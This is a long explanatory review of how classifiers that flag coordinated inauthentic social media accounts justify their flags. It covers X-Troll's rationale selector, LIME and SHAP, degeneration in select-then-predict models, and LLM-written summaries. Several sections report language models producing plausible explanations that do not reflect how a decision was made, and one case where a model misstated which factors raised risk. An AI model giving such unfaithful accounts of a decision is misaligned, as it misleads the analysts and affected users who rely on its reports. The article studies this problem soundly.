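# Explaining Why an Account Was Flagged as Coordinated and Inauthentic: Faithfulness and Usefulness of Rationales

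## Accounts, flags and explanations: the background

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the usual name for covert social media campaigns in which the same people run many accounts under false identities to make a message look more popular, or more independent, than it is. Platforms, governments and research groups search for these accounts partly with software. An account-level classifier is a model that uses the data of a whole account, not a single post, to produce one score or label. If the score is high enough, the system flags the account, which means it passes the account to a person or another system for action. Some classifiers also give a reason for the flag, either by highlighting words in the account's posts or by generating a sentence or two of plain English. An analyst (a trained person who reviews flags) can read that reason before deciding what to do.

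The reason given for a flag may be wrong even when the flag is right, and it may convince reviewers even when the flag is wrong. Little research addresses this exact problem. *X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the explainability of such detectors as largely unexplored, and much of the evidence on how reviewers use explanations comes from the neighbouring fields of bot detection, content moderation and workplace monitoring.

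### What counts as coordinated and inauthentic

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people, who aim to deceive Meta or its users or to evade enforcement. It counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour when it is particularly sophisticated, "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators "use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic".

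Meta's rule is "agnostic of content or ideology", so it applies whatever the posts are about. An older version in the policy's change log also required that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", but Meta has since dropped that condition. In principle, a sophisticated network of false identities that sold diet pills could now meet the definition. Meta also notes that it needs additional information or context to enforce this part of the policy, so a reviewer who had only a page of posts would struggle to apply it.

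Automation is separate from inauthenticity. A bot is an account run by software, and it need not be deceptive, since X permits automated accounts if they carry a label. People also run many deceptive accounts by hand. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes fully automated botnets from partly automated "cyborgs" and from troll armies staffed by people. A troll account of this kind is an inauthentic account that people run for a campaign, often a state's. People who post insults to provoke strangers are also called trolls, but their accounts may be authentic.

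Genuine campaigning is harder to separate, because campaigners coordinate too. X's *Authenticity* (2025) expressly allows people to coordinate authentically with others for or against a cause, to use pseudonyms, and to have up to ten accounts for different purposes. But it also forbids repeatedly posting near-identical text and arranging to swap likes and reposts, and keen volunteers do both. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

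A mistake by Meta in October 2026 shows how automated flagging can go wrong. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reported that Meta took the protest group's Instagram account offline for about 90 minutes on 17 October, while thousands of its events were under way, and that the group could not post again until after 5 p.m. A Meta spokesperson called the suspension an error and said that posting at very high frequency can trigger automated systems. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Finally Explains No Kings Suspension as AI Tool Triggers Bot Alarm* (2026), Meta gave a fuller explanation two days later, attributing the alarm to activity linked to a tool based on the AI model Claude, though it remained unclear who had operated the tool. The alarm concerned automation, although the campaign and its supporters were real.

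Three days before that error, X announced that it had suspended about 13,000 accounts over alleged influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia, ahead of the US midterm elections of 3 November. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety team uses "a variety of detection methods" and found these accounts through "proactive sweeps and investigations". X did not break the total down by country.

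The 13,000 accounts suspended in October are a small number for X. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that X told British members of parliament it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. The October suspensions come to about one account for every 60,000 in that total, though the ratio is rough because the periods differ. Google's *influence operations bulletin q2 2026* (2026) lists 1,763 YouTube channels terminated in an investigation of operations linked to China and 505 in one linked to Russia, with a sentence or two on what each network uploaded.

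### What a classifier reads, and where its labels come from

Botometer, for years the best-known bot detector, computes more than 1,200 features for an account. Da San Martino and colleagues sort them into four groups: profile (e.g. the account's age and biography), social network structure (e.g. whom it follows and who reposts it), content (e.g. the words and sentiment of its posts), and timing (e.g. the hours when it is active). Detectors that use only one of these groups are usually easier to evade, since an operator has only one kind of behaviour to disguise.

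X-Troll, the system that Tian and colleagues built, classifies accounts from the text of their posts. Its input is an account's timeline, meaning all the posts from that account that the classifier reads. A language model turns each post into a list of numbers, a second network adjusts each list in light of the other posts, and the system then takes a weighted average of the lists. It uses this average to predict whether the account is a troll account and, if so, which campaign it belongs to.

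A detector that judges accounts one at a time does not observe coordination directly. Early detectors worked this way, and researchers then inferred that clusters of malicious accounts were coordinated. Later systems look at groups of accounts from the start, but a flag from an account-level classifier means something like "this account resembles accounts from known campaigns". That is weaker than a finding that the account worked with others, and an explanation of the flag can at best explain the resemblance.

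The analyst's job is harder when campaign accounts are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts it will flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 8 flags in 100 are right. These numbers are invented, and a system that screens accounts before scoring them would do better, but an analyst may still spend most of the day reviewing genuine accounts.

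A classifier needs labeled examples to learn the resemblance. Da San Martino and colleagues warned that a real ground truth is usually missing, that researchers held conflicting definitions of a malicious account, and that human annotators largely fail to spot sophisticated bots and trolls. Accounts that a platform has removed and then released as data are an attractive substitute, though their labels are in effect the platform's decisions. Tian and colleagues, for example, used accounts that Twitter released from the operations of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran troll accounts.

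Outsiders can rarely check that decision. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta draws on her years of analysing takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory. She writes that platforms could see IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts, which researchers could not, and that even these signals did not always establish who was running a network. The observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024, and the additional evidence it collected sometimes supported the platform's characterisation and sometimes did not.

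In October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers six data sets from networks it had removed, three of which it linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta counts 705,864 tweets in them, of which 592,333 (84 per cent) received no likes. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* shows how much the attribution depended on what Twitter reported. All six networks appeared to operate from the United States, based on the locations users gave and some technical indicators that Twitter described. Other indicators pointed to China for three networks and to Iran for the other three, one of which also had indicators pointing to Israel. The analysts cautioned that a sophisticated operator may manipulate such indicators.

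Researchers had good access that year. DiResta complains that in 2026 platforms still remove networks but the independent scrutiny has gone. Earlier in the year X announced a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which roughly 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy, and she points out that X did not explain what the rest had been doing. Investigators who work only from public data quickly run into limits. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes one account that the research firm Graphika had flagged. It had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog on Philippine culture, but it now posted pro-China and divisive US-focused content. Graphika could not determine whether someone had hijacked the account or its original owner had sold it or lost control of it.

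Inauthentic accounts can also be mislabeled as genuine. DiResta recalls that the observatory found accounts still active on X that Meta had identified as inauthentic, including 81 linked to China. A researcher who collects "ordinary" users from a platform that has missed such accounts will include some troll accounts in the training data as genuine ones.

A platform may remove an account because of its logins and devices, and a researcher may then train a classifier on the text of the account's posts. The classifier learns to reproduce the platform's verdict from different evidence. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier's score would therefore not show why the platform removed the accounts in the training data, or whether it was right to do so.

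### Two kinds of explanation, and three questions to ask

A rationale is a subset of the words in the input, offered as the evidence for a decision and usually shown as highlighting. A summary is a generated explanation in ordinary language. One pipeline can produce both. In X-Troll, a selector picks a small number of words from across the account's timeline, and a generator writes the summary from them.

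An invented account will serve as a running example. Its profile is that of a mother in Ohio, and it has published 400 posts. A classifier reads the text of the posts and nothing else: no profile, no times, no followers. It returns a score of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the platform sends every account above 0.80 to an analyst. (The score is not a 92 per cent chance that the account is inauthentic. It would be one only if someone had checked that about 92 in 100 accounts with this score turn out to be so.) The analyst sees three highlighted phrases:

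- "ask who counts the ballots"
- "as a mom in Ohio"
- "they will never tell you"

A summary appears below them: "This account poses as an Ohio mother and repeatedly casts doubt on the honesty of elections. The wording and timing of its posts match a coordinated foreign campaign." Nobody in the example knows yet whether the flag is correct.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the distinction that matters most here, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. They take both terms from earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and their contribution is to insist that researchers evaluate the two separately. They treat usefulness, the degree to which an explanation improves what people do with it, as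 a further question.

The summary of the Ohio account is plausible. Covert campaigns do post in bursts, and an analyst who reads about matching timing will probably accept it as a reason. But the classifier never received the times of the posts, so timing cannot have contributed to the score of 0.92. The sentence about timing is therefore unfaithful, and would be even if the times did match. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that this happens because a text generator trained on explanations written by people learns to produce what people find convincing, with no guarantee that it reflects the model's reasoning.

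A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the score depends mostly on a habit of typing a space before exclamation marks, which happened to be common among the troll accounts in the training data. A rationale that highlighted forty exclamation marks would be faithful, but most analysts would think the software had broken. It might still be more valuable than the three phrases about ballots and Ohio, because an analyst who understood it would see how weak the evidence for the flag was, which the phrases would hide. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

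Usefulness does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Their decisions improve even though the highlights, by construction, have no connection with how the model decided.

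A platform might argue that it wants good decisions and does not much care how it gets them. This argument has some merit for an analyst with a long queue, but less for the owner of a suspended account, who needs to know the actual reason for the decision to contest it. It also assumes that the highlights will keep looking better on correct flags after the operators change their tactics, which nobody could check by looking at the highlights.

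Asking analysts whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also do not expect any method to be faithful in every case, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and must lose something. They ask instead that faithfulness be judged by degree, and allow that a method may be faithful enough on one task, or on one group of similar inputs, and not on another. A good average over thousands of other accounts would therefore not by itself show that these three phrases faithfully explain why the Ohio account was flagged.

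## How the highlighted words are chosen

Software could have picked the Ohio account's three highlighted phrases in two ways, and the analyst's screen would look the same either way. With an attribution method, the classifier first reads all 400 posts and returns a score of 0.92, and a second procedure then estimates how much each word contributed. A select-then-predict model picks the phrases first and computes the score from them. This design aims to prevent any word outside the highlights from affecting the score, but in practice the guarantee has gaps, and X-Troll shows several of them.

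### Scoring words after the decision

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers, called a vector. The simplest attribution method measures how fast the classifier's score changes when those numbers change slightly. If f(x) is the score for an account's text x, and eᵢ is the vector for token i, the importance of the token is

sᵢ = ‖∂f(x) / ∂eᵢ‖

which is the size of the gradient, or slope, at that token. As *The Explanation Game* (2020) describes it, the software then highlights the tokens with the largest gradients. The method is cheap, because one backward pass through the network gives every token's gradient at once. However, a gradient only describes small changes. Suppose the Ohio account posted "ask who counts the ballots" thirty times, and five times would have been enough to push the score to its ceiling. Changing any one of the thirty makes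 almost no difference, so each gets a gradient near zero, although together they explain the flag.

LIME, a widely used alternative, creates many copies of the text with random words missing, scores each copy with the classifier, and fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. A word's coefficient in this model is its importance. If copies without "as a mom in Ohio" score about 0.15 lower than similar copies that contain it, the phrase gets a value of about 0.15. SHAP, a related method, measures how much adding a word changes the score, averaged over many combinations of the other words. The averaging follows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

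*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats LIME and SHAP both as simple models fitted to a complicated model's behaviour near one input. The highlights can then be only as faithful as the fit is accurate, and an accurate fit is hard to get for a whole account. Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026), in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies to explain classifications of single tweets about disasters. A timeline of 400 posts might contain 8,000 words, and 1,000 copies cannot determine a coefficient for every word without strong further assumptions. Anyone using LIME on a timeline would probably have to remove whole posts rather than single words, and accept coarser highlights.

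Another method highlights the tokens with the largest attention weights, which the network uses to combine tokens. This needs no extra computation because the network already calculates the weights. But each weight applies to a vector that may already contain information from other words, so a large weight on "Ohio" does not show that the word "Ohio" mattered. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that attention was not designed for human interpretability, though X-Troll's own selector uses what they call attention scores.

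Attribution can also point to features other than words, and an analyst may find "the account posts during Moscow office hours" a better reason than any phrase. Cyber Science Lab's *TrollSleuth* identifies which state sponsors a troll account from its social engagement, vocabulary, emotional tone, and timing and choice of posting software, and uses these features to explain its answers. It reports an F1 score of 95.48 per cent across four state campaigns, where F1 combines precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

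Some attribution methods learn which features to highlight. *Learning to Explain* (2018) trains a selector to find the k features that share the most information with a finished model's output, with k set by the user. After training, the selector can explain a new input quickly, without the thousand queries that LIME needs. However, it still explains a decision that another model made from the full input.

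### Choosing the words first

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set out the select-then-predict design that much later work builds on. One network, the generator, reads the whole text x and marks each word with z = 1 (keep) or z = 0 (drop). A second network, the encoder, receives only the words that the generator kept and predicts the label y from them. The two train together to minimise a single cost:

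cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term, called the sparsity term, adds a penalty for each word kept, which makes the rationale short. The λ₂ term, called the continuity term, adds a penalty each time a kept word is next to a dropped one, which favours phrases over scattered words. If λ₁ is 0.01, extending a phrase by one word lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.01.

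The training data doesn't mark which words are correct, so the generator has to learn them from the labels. It can't try every possible selection, because a review of 145 words (about the average in the dataset) has more than 10⁴³ of them. Instead, the training procedure samples a few selections for each text, computes the loss for each, and adjusts the generator to make low-loss selections more likely and high-loss ones less likely.

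The researchers tested the method on beer reviews, in which reviewers rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. Annotators had marked which sentences in about 1,000 reviews concerned which aspect. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3 per cent of the words it selected were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6 per cent for an attention-based method and 38.3 per cent for a simpler word-pair model. For palate, the figures were 80.2, 65.3 and 24.9 per cent. These figures measure plausibility, or agreement with human readers. The case for faithfulness rests on the method's design. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the design's advantage as a certification of exclusion, meaning that an unselected word is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction.

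That would be a valuable guarantee for a flagged account. If the score of 0.92 came from the three phrases alone, the analyst could ignore the rest of the timeline when asking why the classifier raised the flag. (They would still need to read it when asking whether the flag was right.)

### X-Troll's selector, step by step

X-Troll applies this idea to whole accounts. Algorithm 1 in the paper by Tian and colleagues runs as follows:

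1. Join all the account's posts into one long text.
2. Compute a vector Hᵢ for each token, using the text around it as context.
3. Give each token a score between 0 and 1, aᵢ = σ(wₐ·Hᵢ + bₐ), where wₐ and bₐ are learned and σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range.
4. Keep the tokens that score above 0.5.
5. If these exceed a set fraction of the timeline, keep only the highest-scoring ones, up to the cap.
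6. Adjust the selection to reduce the continuity penalty, Σ |rₖ − rₖ₋₁|, where r is 1 for a selected token and 0 otherwise.
7. Pool the selected tokens' vectors into one (by averaging them, for example) and compute the troll label from it.

A timeline of six tokens with a cap of one third is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
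| Score | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Above 0.5? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Within the cap? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four tokens pass the threshold, but the cap allows two, so tokens 1 and 3 remain. The selection switches on or off after tokens 1, 2 and 3, so its continuity cost is 3. Two adjacent tokens would have a continuity cost of 1 at the start or end of the text and 2 in the middle.

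The final selection depends on how the system weighs scores against continuity. Minimising the continuity penalty alone would be pointless, since selecting nothing gives a penalty of 0. The algorithm lists a continuity weight among its inputs, but the paper gives no formula that uses it. Suppose the system maximises the total score minus the weight times the continuity penalty. It then selects tokens 1 and 3 if the weight is below about 0.19. Above that, it selects tokens 1 and 2, and the analyst sees token 2 highlighted even though its score of 0.40 was below the threshold. A word may therefore be highlighted only because it is next to an important one. This is a reasonable trade-off for readable phrases, but analysts should know about it.

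It is also unclear how the selector is trained, because Tian and colleagues do not name their method. In the algorithm as printed, the token scores affect the label only through a yes-or-no choice, and a slight change in a score usually leaves that choice the same. Ordinary gradient training therefore cannot update the selector. Lei and colleagues get around this by sampling, and many later systems use a smooth approximation to the yes-or-no choice.

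The first step, joining the posts, can also produce more text than the model accepts. The Internet Research Agency accounts in the data average more than 2,200 posts each, which comes to over 30,000 tokens even at 15 tokens a post. Gemma-7B, the base model that performed best, accepts about 8,000 tokens at a time. The system must have shortened or split such timelines, but the paper gives no rule for doing so. Any post the system cut could not affect the score or appear in the highlights.

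### What X-Troll learned from, and how well it detects

The data contain 358 troll accounts from three campaigns, and only 31 of these accounts are from the Internet Research Agency. The number of posts per account varies greatly, as calculated from the totals that Tian and colleagues report.

| Group | Troll accounts | Posts per troll account | Non-troll accounts | Posts per non-troll account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
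| Russia, anti-NATO | 70 | 381 | 140 | 264 |
| Russia, Internet Research Agency | 31 | 2,223 | 100 | 345 |
| China, Xinjiang | 257 | 94 | 1,444 | 247 |
| Random users | none | none | 2,000 | 20 |

More than half of the non-troll accounts are random users with about 20 posts each. A classifier could do fairly well on them by learning to treat very short timelines as genuine, and the highlighted phrases would not show this. There are also only 31 Russian accounts. The researchers used 20 per cent of their annotated data for testing, which would be about six of these accounts, so one mistake would matter a lot. The dates are also puzzling, because the paper dates Twitter's ban of the accounts to October 2018 but links to disclosures from 2021, and its sample of annotated posts concerns the Syrian conflict in 2020.

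X-Troll reached an F1 of 0.648 in troll detection with no labeled examples of the target task, 0.682 with one example and 0.717 with five. The same Gemma model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.585, 0.630 and 0.680. Tian and colleagues present the 3.7-point difference at five examples as the gain over the best baseline, but an earlier detector, MetaTroll, scored 0.689 with five examples, so that gain is 2.8 points. GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 0.618.

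The full system, trained on all the training data, reached a good score of 0.885. If about 9 per cent of the test accounts were trolls, as in the whole data set, and precision and recall were both 0.885, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1.1 per cent of genuine accounts. That is slightly more than the 1 per cent in the invented example earlier, so even with this score, most of its flags would also be wrong on a platform where trolls are as rare as in that example.

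X-Troll also contains four adapters, which are small add-ons that teach a language model a new task without changing its original weights. If W is one of the model's original weight matrices, an adapter replaces it with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. Each adapter has its own training data:

- The appraisal adapter learned from expert labels on who or what a post targets, its sentiment, and the persona that the author adopts.
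- The propaganda identification adapter learned to tell whether a post contains propaganda.
- The propaganda strategy adapter learned to name the technique, such as loaded language or an appeal to fear.
- The task adapter learned directly from the troll labels.

The experts annotated 586 posts for appraisal, all from troll accounts. The appraisal adapter therefore had no annotated examples of genuine users expressing strong views, and comparing trolls with those users is what an analyst cares about most.

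The system then combines the adapters' outputs h₁ to h₄ in a weighted sum:

h = Σₖ αₖhₖ, with αₖ = exp(wₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

The weights αₖ are the same for every account, because they are computed only from the wₖ, each a single number fixed in training. The Ohio mother and a proven Internet Research Agency account would get the same four weights, so the weights can't support an explanation such as "this account was flagged mostly for its propaganda strategy".

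Tian and colleagues nonetheless report different weights for different campaigns, such as 0.43 on propaganda strategy for the anti-NATO accounts and 0.39 on appraisal for the Internet Research Agency accounts. They interpret these weights as signs of each campaign's strategic doctrine. The printed formula cannot produce such differences within one trained model, so they must have trained separate models or computed the weights in some other way. Even if the weights did vary by account, they would not measure contributions, because a large weight on a vector close to zero adds very little.

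Removing an adapter and measuring how much performance drops is better evidence of what the adapter does. When Tian and colleagues removed the task adapter, F1 fell from 0.885 to 0.810. It fell to 0.822 without the appraisal adapter, 0.828 without propaganda identification and 0.835 without propaganda strategy. All four adapters appear to help on average, but an average over a test set does not explain any single flag. Tian and colleagues never removed the selector in their detection experiments. They state that selecting and classifying jointly outperforms using separate stages, but none of their detection results tests that claim.

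### How unselected words reach the classifier

Unselected words are certain to have no effect on the classification only if the classifier receives only the selected words. X-Troll computes word vectors from the whole timeline before it selects any words, then passes the selected words' vectors to the classifier, so those vectors can carry information from unselected words.

A very simple encoder might give each token two numbers. The first identifies the word. The second is the share of exclamation marks in the whole timeline that have a space before them, the typing habit from the earlier example. If the selector picks "Ohio", the classifier receives both numbers for that word but uses only the second to return 0.92. The analyst sees "Ohio" highlighted and no exclamation marks in the rationale.

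Real encoders mix information between tokens less neatly, but they do mix it, which is how a model can give "bank" one vector in a post about rivers and another in a post about loans. Three of the four base models that Tian and colleagues tried are decoder-only, so each token's vector normally draws only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for a word in the last post can therefore carry traces of everything the account wrote earlier, while the vector for the first word carries almost no information beyond the word itself.

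No one has measured how much X-Troll depends on this. The selected vectors might mostly reflect the selected words, which would make the highlights nearly faithful, but the design does not guarantee it.

There is a straightforward repair, which is to throw the vectors away after the selection and encode the selected words again on their own. Nguyen and colleagues do this in their disaster classifier. In one of their examples the selector keeps "Tree uprooted and whole wall collapsed" from a tweet about a possible tornado. The system replaces every other word with an asterisk, and a second encoder reads the masked text and predicts the category. (It treats the tweet's image in a similar way, blurring the parts that do not support the label.)

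Their system's F1, averaged over the categories, was 0.822, slightly below the 0.834 of the best competitor, which gives no rationales. However, the researchers trained their selector on words that three annotators had marked, and nobody has marked the incriminating words in thousands of troll timelines. Disaster tweets are also easier to explain, because a phrase about a collapsed wall more or less states the tweet's category, whereas no phrase states that an account belongs to a covert network.

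*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) separates the stages more strictly. One model assigns importance scores to the full text, an extractor uses the scores to cut out a passage, and an independent classifier trains and runs only on such passages. The scores may come from attention or any other method, and they need not be faithful to the model that produced them, because that model does not make the final decision. A developer could therefore keep X-Troll's selector and attach a new classifier whose input is only the selected text, not the full timeline.

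X-Troll follows *FR* (folded rationalization, 2022) in using one encoder for both selecting and predicting, but the two differ in what the predictor receives. *FR* masks the text and runs the encoder again on only the selected words. X-Troll's algorithm reuses the vectors from the encoder's first pass over the full text, and so loses the separation that made the original design attractive.

### When the choice of words gives away the label

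Even when the selected words are encoded again, the selector still reads the whole timeline and can pass on what it has learned through its choice of words. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example of this problem, which researchers call degeneration. The selector picks one comma for every text in one class and one full stop for every text in the other. The classifier learns this code and predicts almost perfectly from the selected words alone, as the design requires, even though those words explain nothing.

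The code can work with any words, because the position of the selected word can convey the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the labels contain no noise and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector can convey the class by choosing at most one feature. For example, it might select the first word of a timeline for a troll and the second word for a genuine user. The penalty on the number of selected features, which keeps rationales short enough to read, also makes such a one-feature code the preferred solution.

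Most training runs for *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) degenerated in this way, with the network selecting the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. The researchers compared where the selected sentences fell in the two classes and rejected any version of the model in which the positions differed by more than 20 per cent. The same check would be easy to run on a troll detector by comparing the positions of the highlights in flagged and unflagged timelines, but Tian and colleagues do not report one.

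Liu and colleagues explain why it can happen even when the data contain no misleading patterns. If 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, the full stops carry no information about sentiment. But early in training, the selector might by chance pick a full stop in 80 of the positive reviews and only 20 of the negative ones. Then 80 per cent of the full stops that the classifier receives come from positive reviews, so it learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. This rewards the selector for picking full stops in positive reviews even more often.

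To test the idea, the researchers removed the selector's incentive to help the classifier, so the selector picked an essentially random 10 per cent of each beer review. A classifier trained on these fragments still reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first classifier was not as accurate on new reviews, so ordinary testing would catch a case this extreme. X-Troll's F1 of 0.885 was measured on accounts held out of training, so it cannot be entirely an artefact of this kind.

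Milder cases can still go undetected in testing. In the same paper, a standard select-then-predict model classified hotel reviews on service with 97.5 per cent accuracy, but the words it selected matched those people had marked with an F1 of only 33.5 per cent. A model may rely on good evidence that people overlook, but the result shows that it can be accurate even when its highlights are mostly about something else. X-Troll's detection scores are therefore not evidence that its highlights are reliable.

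*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) found more severe degeneration with large pre-trained language models than with older networks. The selector often chose meaningless tokens from which the classifier could still predict the label. Results collected by Liu and colleagues also suggest this. On reviews of a beer's appearance, the standard method matched the human markings with an F1 of 48.8 per cent when it used a small recurrent network, but 20.0 per cent with BERT, an early pre-trained language model. The recurrent network's figure comes from their own runs and BERT's from another paper, so the comparison is rough. X-Troll's base models are far larger than BERT, and it is not known whether they degenerate more or less.

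Tian and colleagues cite *FR* as the reason for expecting their shared design to reduce degeneration. This is reasonable, since a shared encoder did help in earlier experiments, but Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *FR*, now write that such fixes can still fail. Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which searches each text for words that the classifier will assign to the wrong class. If the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and the classifier labels it "positive", the full stop was never real evidence. The training then pushes the classifier towards a 50/50 prediction on whatever the attacker found.

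On the appearance reviews, with about 10 per cent of the words selected, the attacker raised the match with human markings from 48.8 to 57.8 per cent for the standard method and from 50.8 to 57.7 per cent for *FR*. Both the shared encoder and the attacker therefore leave considerable room for improvement. The attacker might suit troll detection, because if it kept finding "they will never tell you" in genuine timelines, it would weaken the classifier's reliance on that phrase, which is probably what a platform would want.

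One method rules out these codes completely. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) has the selector uncover features in rounds. Each choice may depend only on the values already uncovered, and the selector cannot drop a feature once it has uncovered it. The paper proves that the choices therefore cannot carry information about the rest of the input. The drawback is that the selector has to make its first choice without any information about the particular input. That seems acceptable for a patient's test results, where a doctor also starts with a standard test and then decides what to order next. With 400 posts in no fixed format, the first choices would be little better than opening posts at random, and the selector might use up its whole allowance before it found a telling phrase.

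### Three descriptions of the link in X-Troll

How far this applies to X-Troll depends on how its highlights relate to its label. Tian and colleagues describe that relation in three ways.

Their problem statement has one function that classifies the account from its whole timeline, and a selector that takes the timeline and the label. The true label of a new account is unknown, so the selector would have to use the predicted one. The highlights would then be chosen after the decision, as in an attribution method. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations made with the predicted class can leak that class and leave out features that count against it, which makes the prediction look more certain than it is. For the Ohio account, such a selector could search 400 posts for the few phrases that sound like a campaign and skip years of messages about school lunches, so the analyst would see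 only the evidence for flagging the account.

In the overview diagram, by contrast, the combined output of the four adapters goes to a linear classifier, and the selector picks words for the summary generator. The label and the highlights have a common source, but neither depends on the other, so the selector could highlight different words without changing the score of 0.92.

The selection affects the label only in Algorithm 1, and even there the vectors of the selected words contain information from the rest of the timeline. Under any of the three descriptions, therefore, the exclamation marks could drive the Ohio account's score without appearing in its highlights, though in Algorithm 1 they could do so only through those vectors.

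A reader would have to check the source code linked in the paper to find out which computation produced the F1 of 0.885. The developers could also report the F1 that X-Troll achieves when it re-encodes the selected words by themselves before classifying the account.

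## How the written summary is produced

A system can write its summary after making the decision, write it from the words that a selector picked, or write it first and then base the decision on it. The analyst reviewing the Ohio account would see the same two sentences in all three cases, but the score of 0.92 can depend on the summary's wording only if the system writes the summary first.

### Summaries written after the decision

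The easiest method, which works with any detector, is to give a language model the account's posts and the classifier's label and ask it to explain the label. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this rationalizing, as opposed to reasoning, where the model writes its explanation from the input alone. Nothing in this method connects the explanation to the classifier's computation. If spaces before exclamation marks had produced the flag, the language model would probably still write about ballots and Ohio. Given the opposite label, it could describe the same 400 posts as the work of a worried mother.

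*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that gives a plausible rationale should be credited with generating rationales, but not with explaining the decision. It points out that people have the same weakness, since they can give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly manipulated.

Asking a model to explain its own judgement doesn't remove the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models judge writers' ages from their writing, then revealed the answer and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. In separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. Its self-criticism was therefore not a sign of good judgement, though each session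 started afresh, so the model had no chance to learn from its earlier explanations.

Developers often add attribution scores to the prompt to try to tie the text to the classifier. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a Singapore bank uses to find money mules, customers whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A classifier scores each customer from 280 features. A language model then receives the score and the ten largest SHAP values, with their directions, and writes a narrative for the analyst. The prompt forbids the model to cite any other feature or to speculate, and analysts rate the narratives from time to time.

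Analysts confirmed 89 per cent of this system's alerts, compared with 61 per cent under the bank's older rules. Most of that improvement presumably comes from the classifier. But the analysts could see the narratives when they decided, so persuasive writing could also have raised the confirmation rate.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a similar system for loan applications and checked what it wrote. The prompt listed four factors and the direction of each one's effect. In one audited case, the language model described three factors as raising the applicant's risk, although their attribution scores indicated that they lowered it. They conclude that prompt instructions are not enough and that someone must check the text after the model writes it.

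One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so a current model would probably be more reliable at copying whether each feature raised or lowered the score. But the attributions also contributed to the problem. SHAP and LIME mostly agreed on which ten features mattered but not on their order, and an applicant's income raised the score about as often as it lowered it. A language model that relies on what usually makes a borrower risky will often get the direction of such a feature wrong. For the Ohio account, an attribution method might find that "as a mom in Ohio" lowered the score, while the summary presents the phrase as evidence of a false persona.

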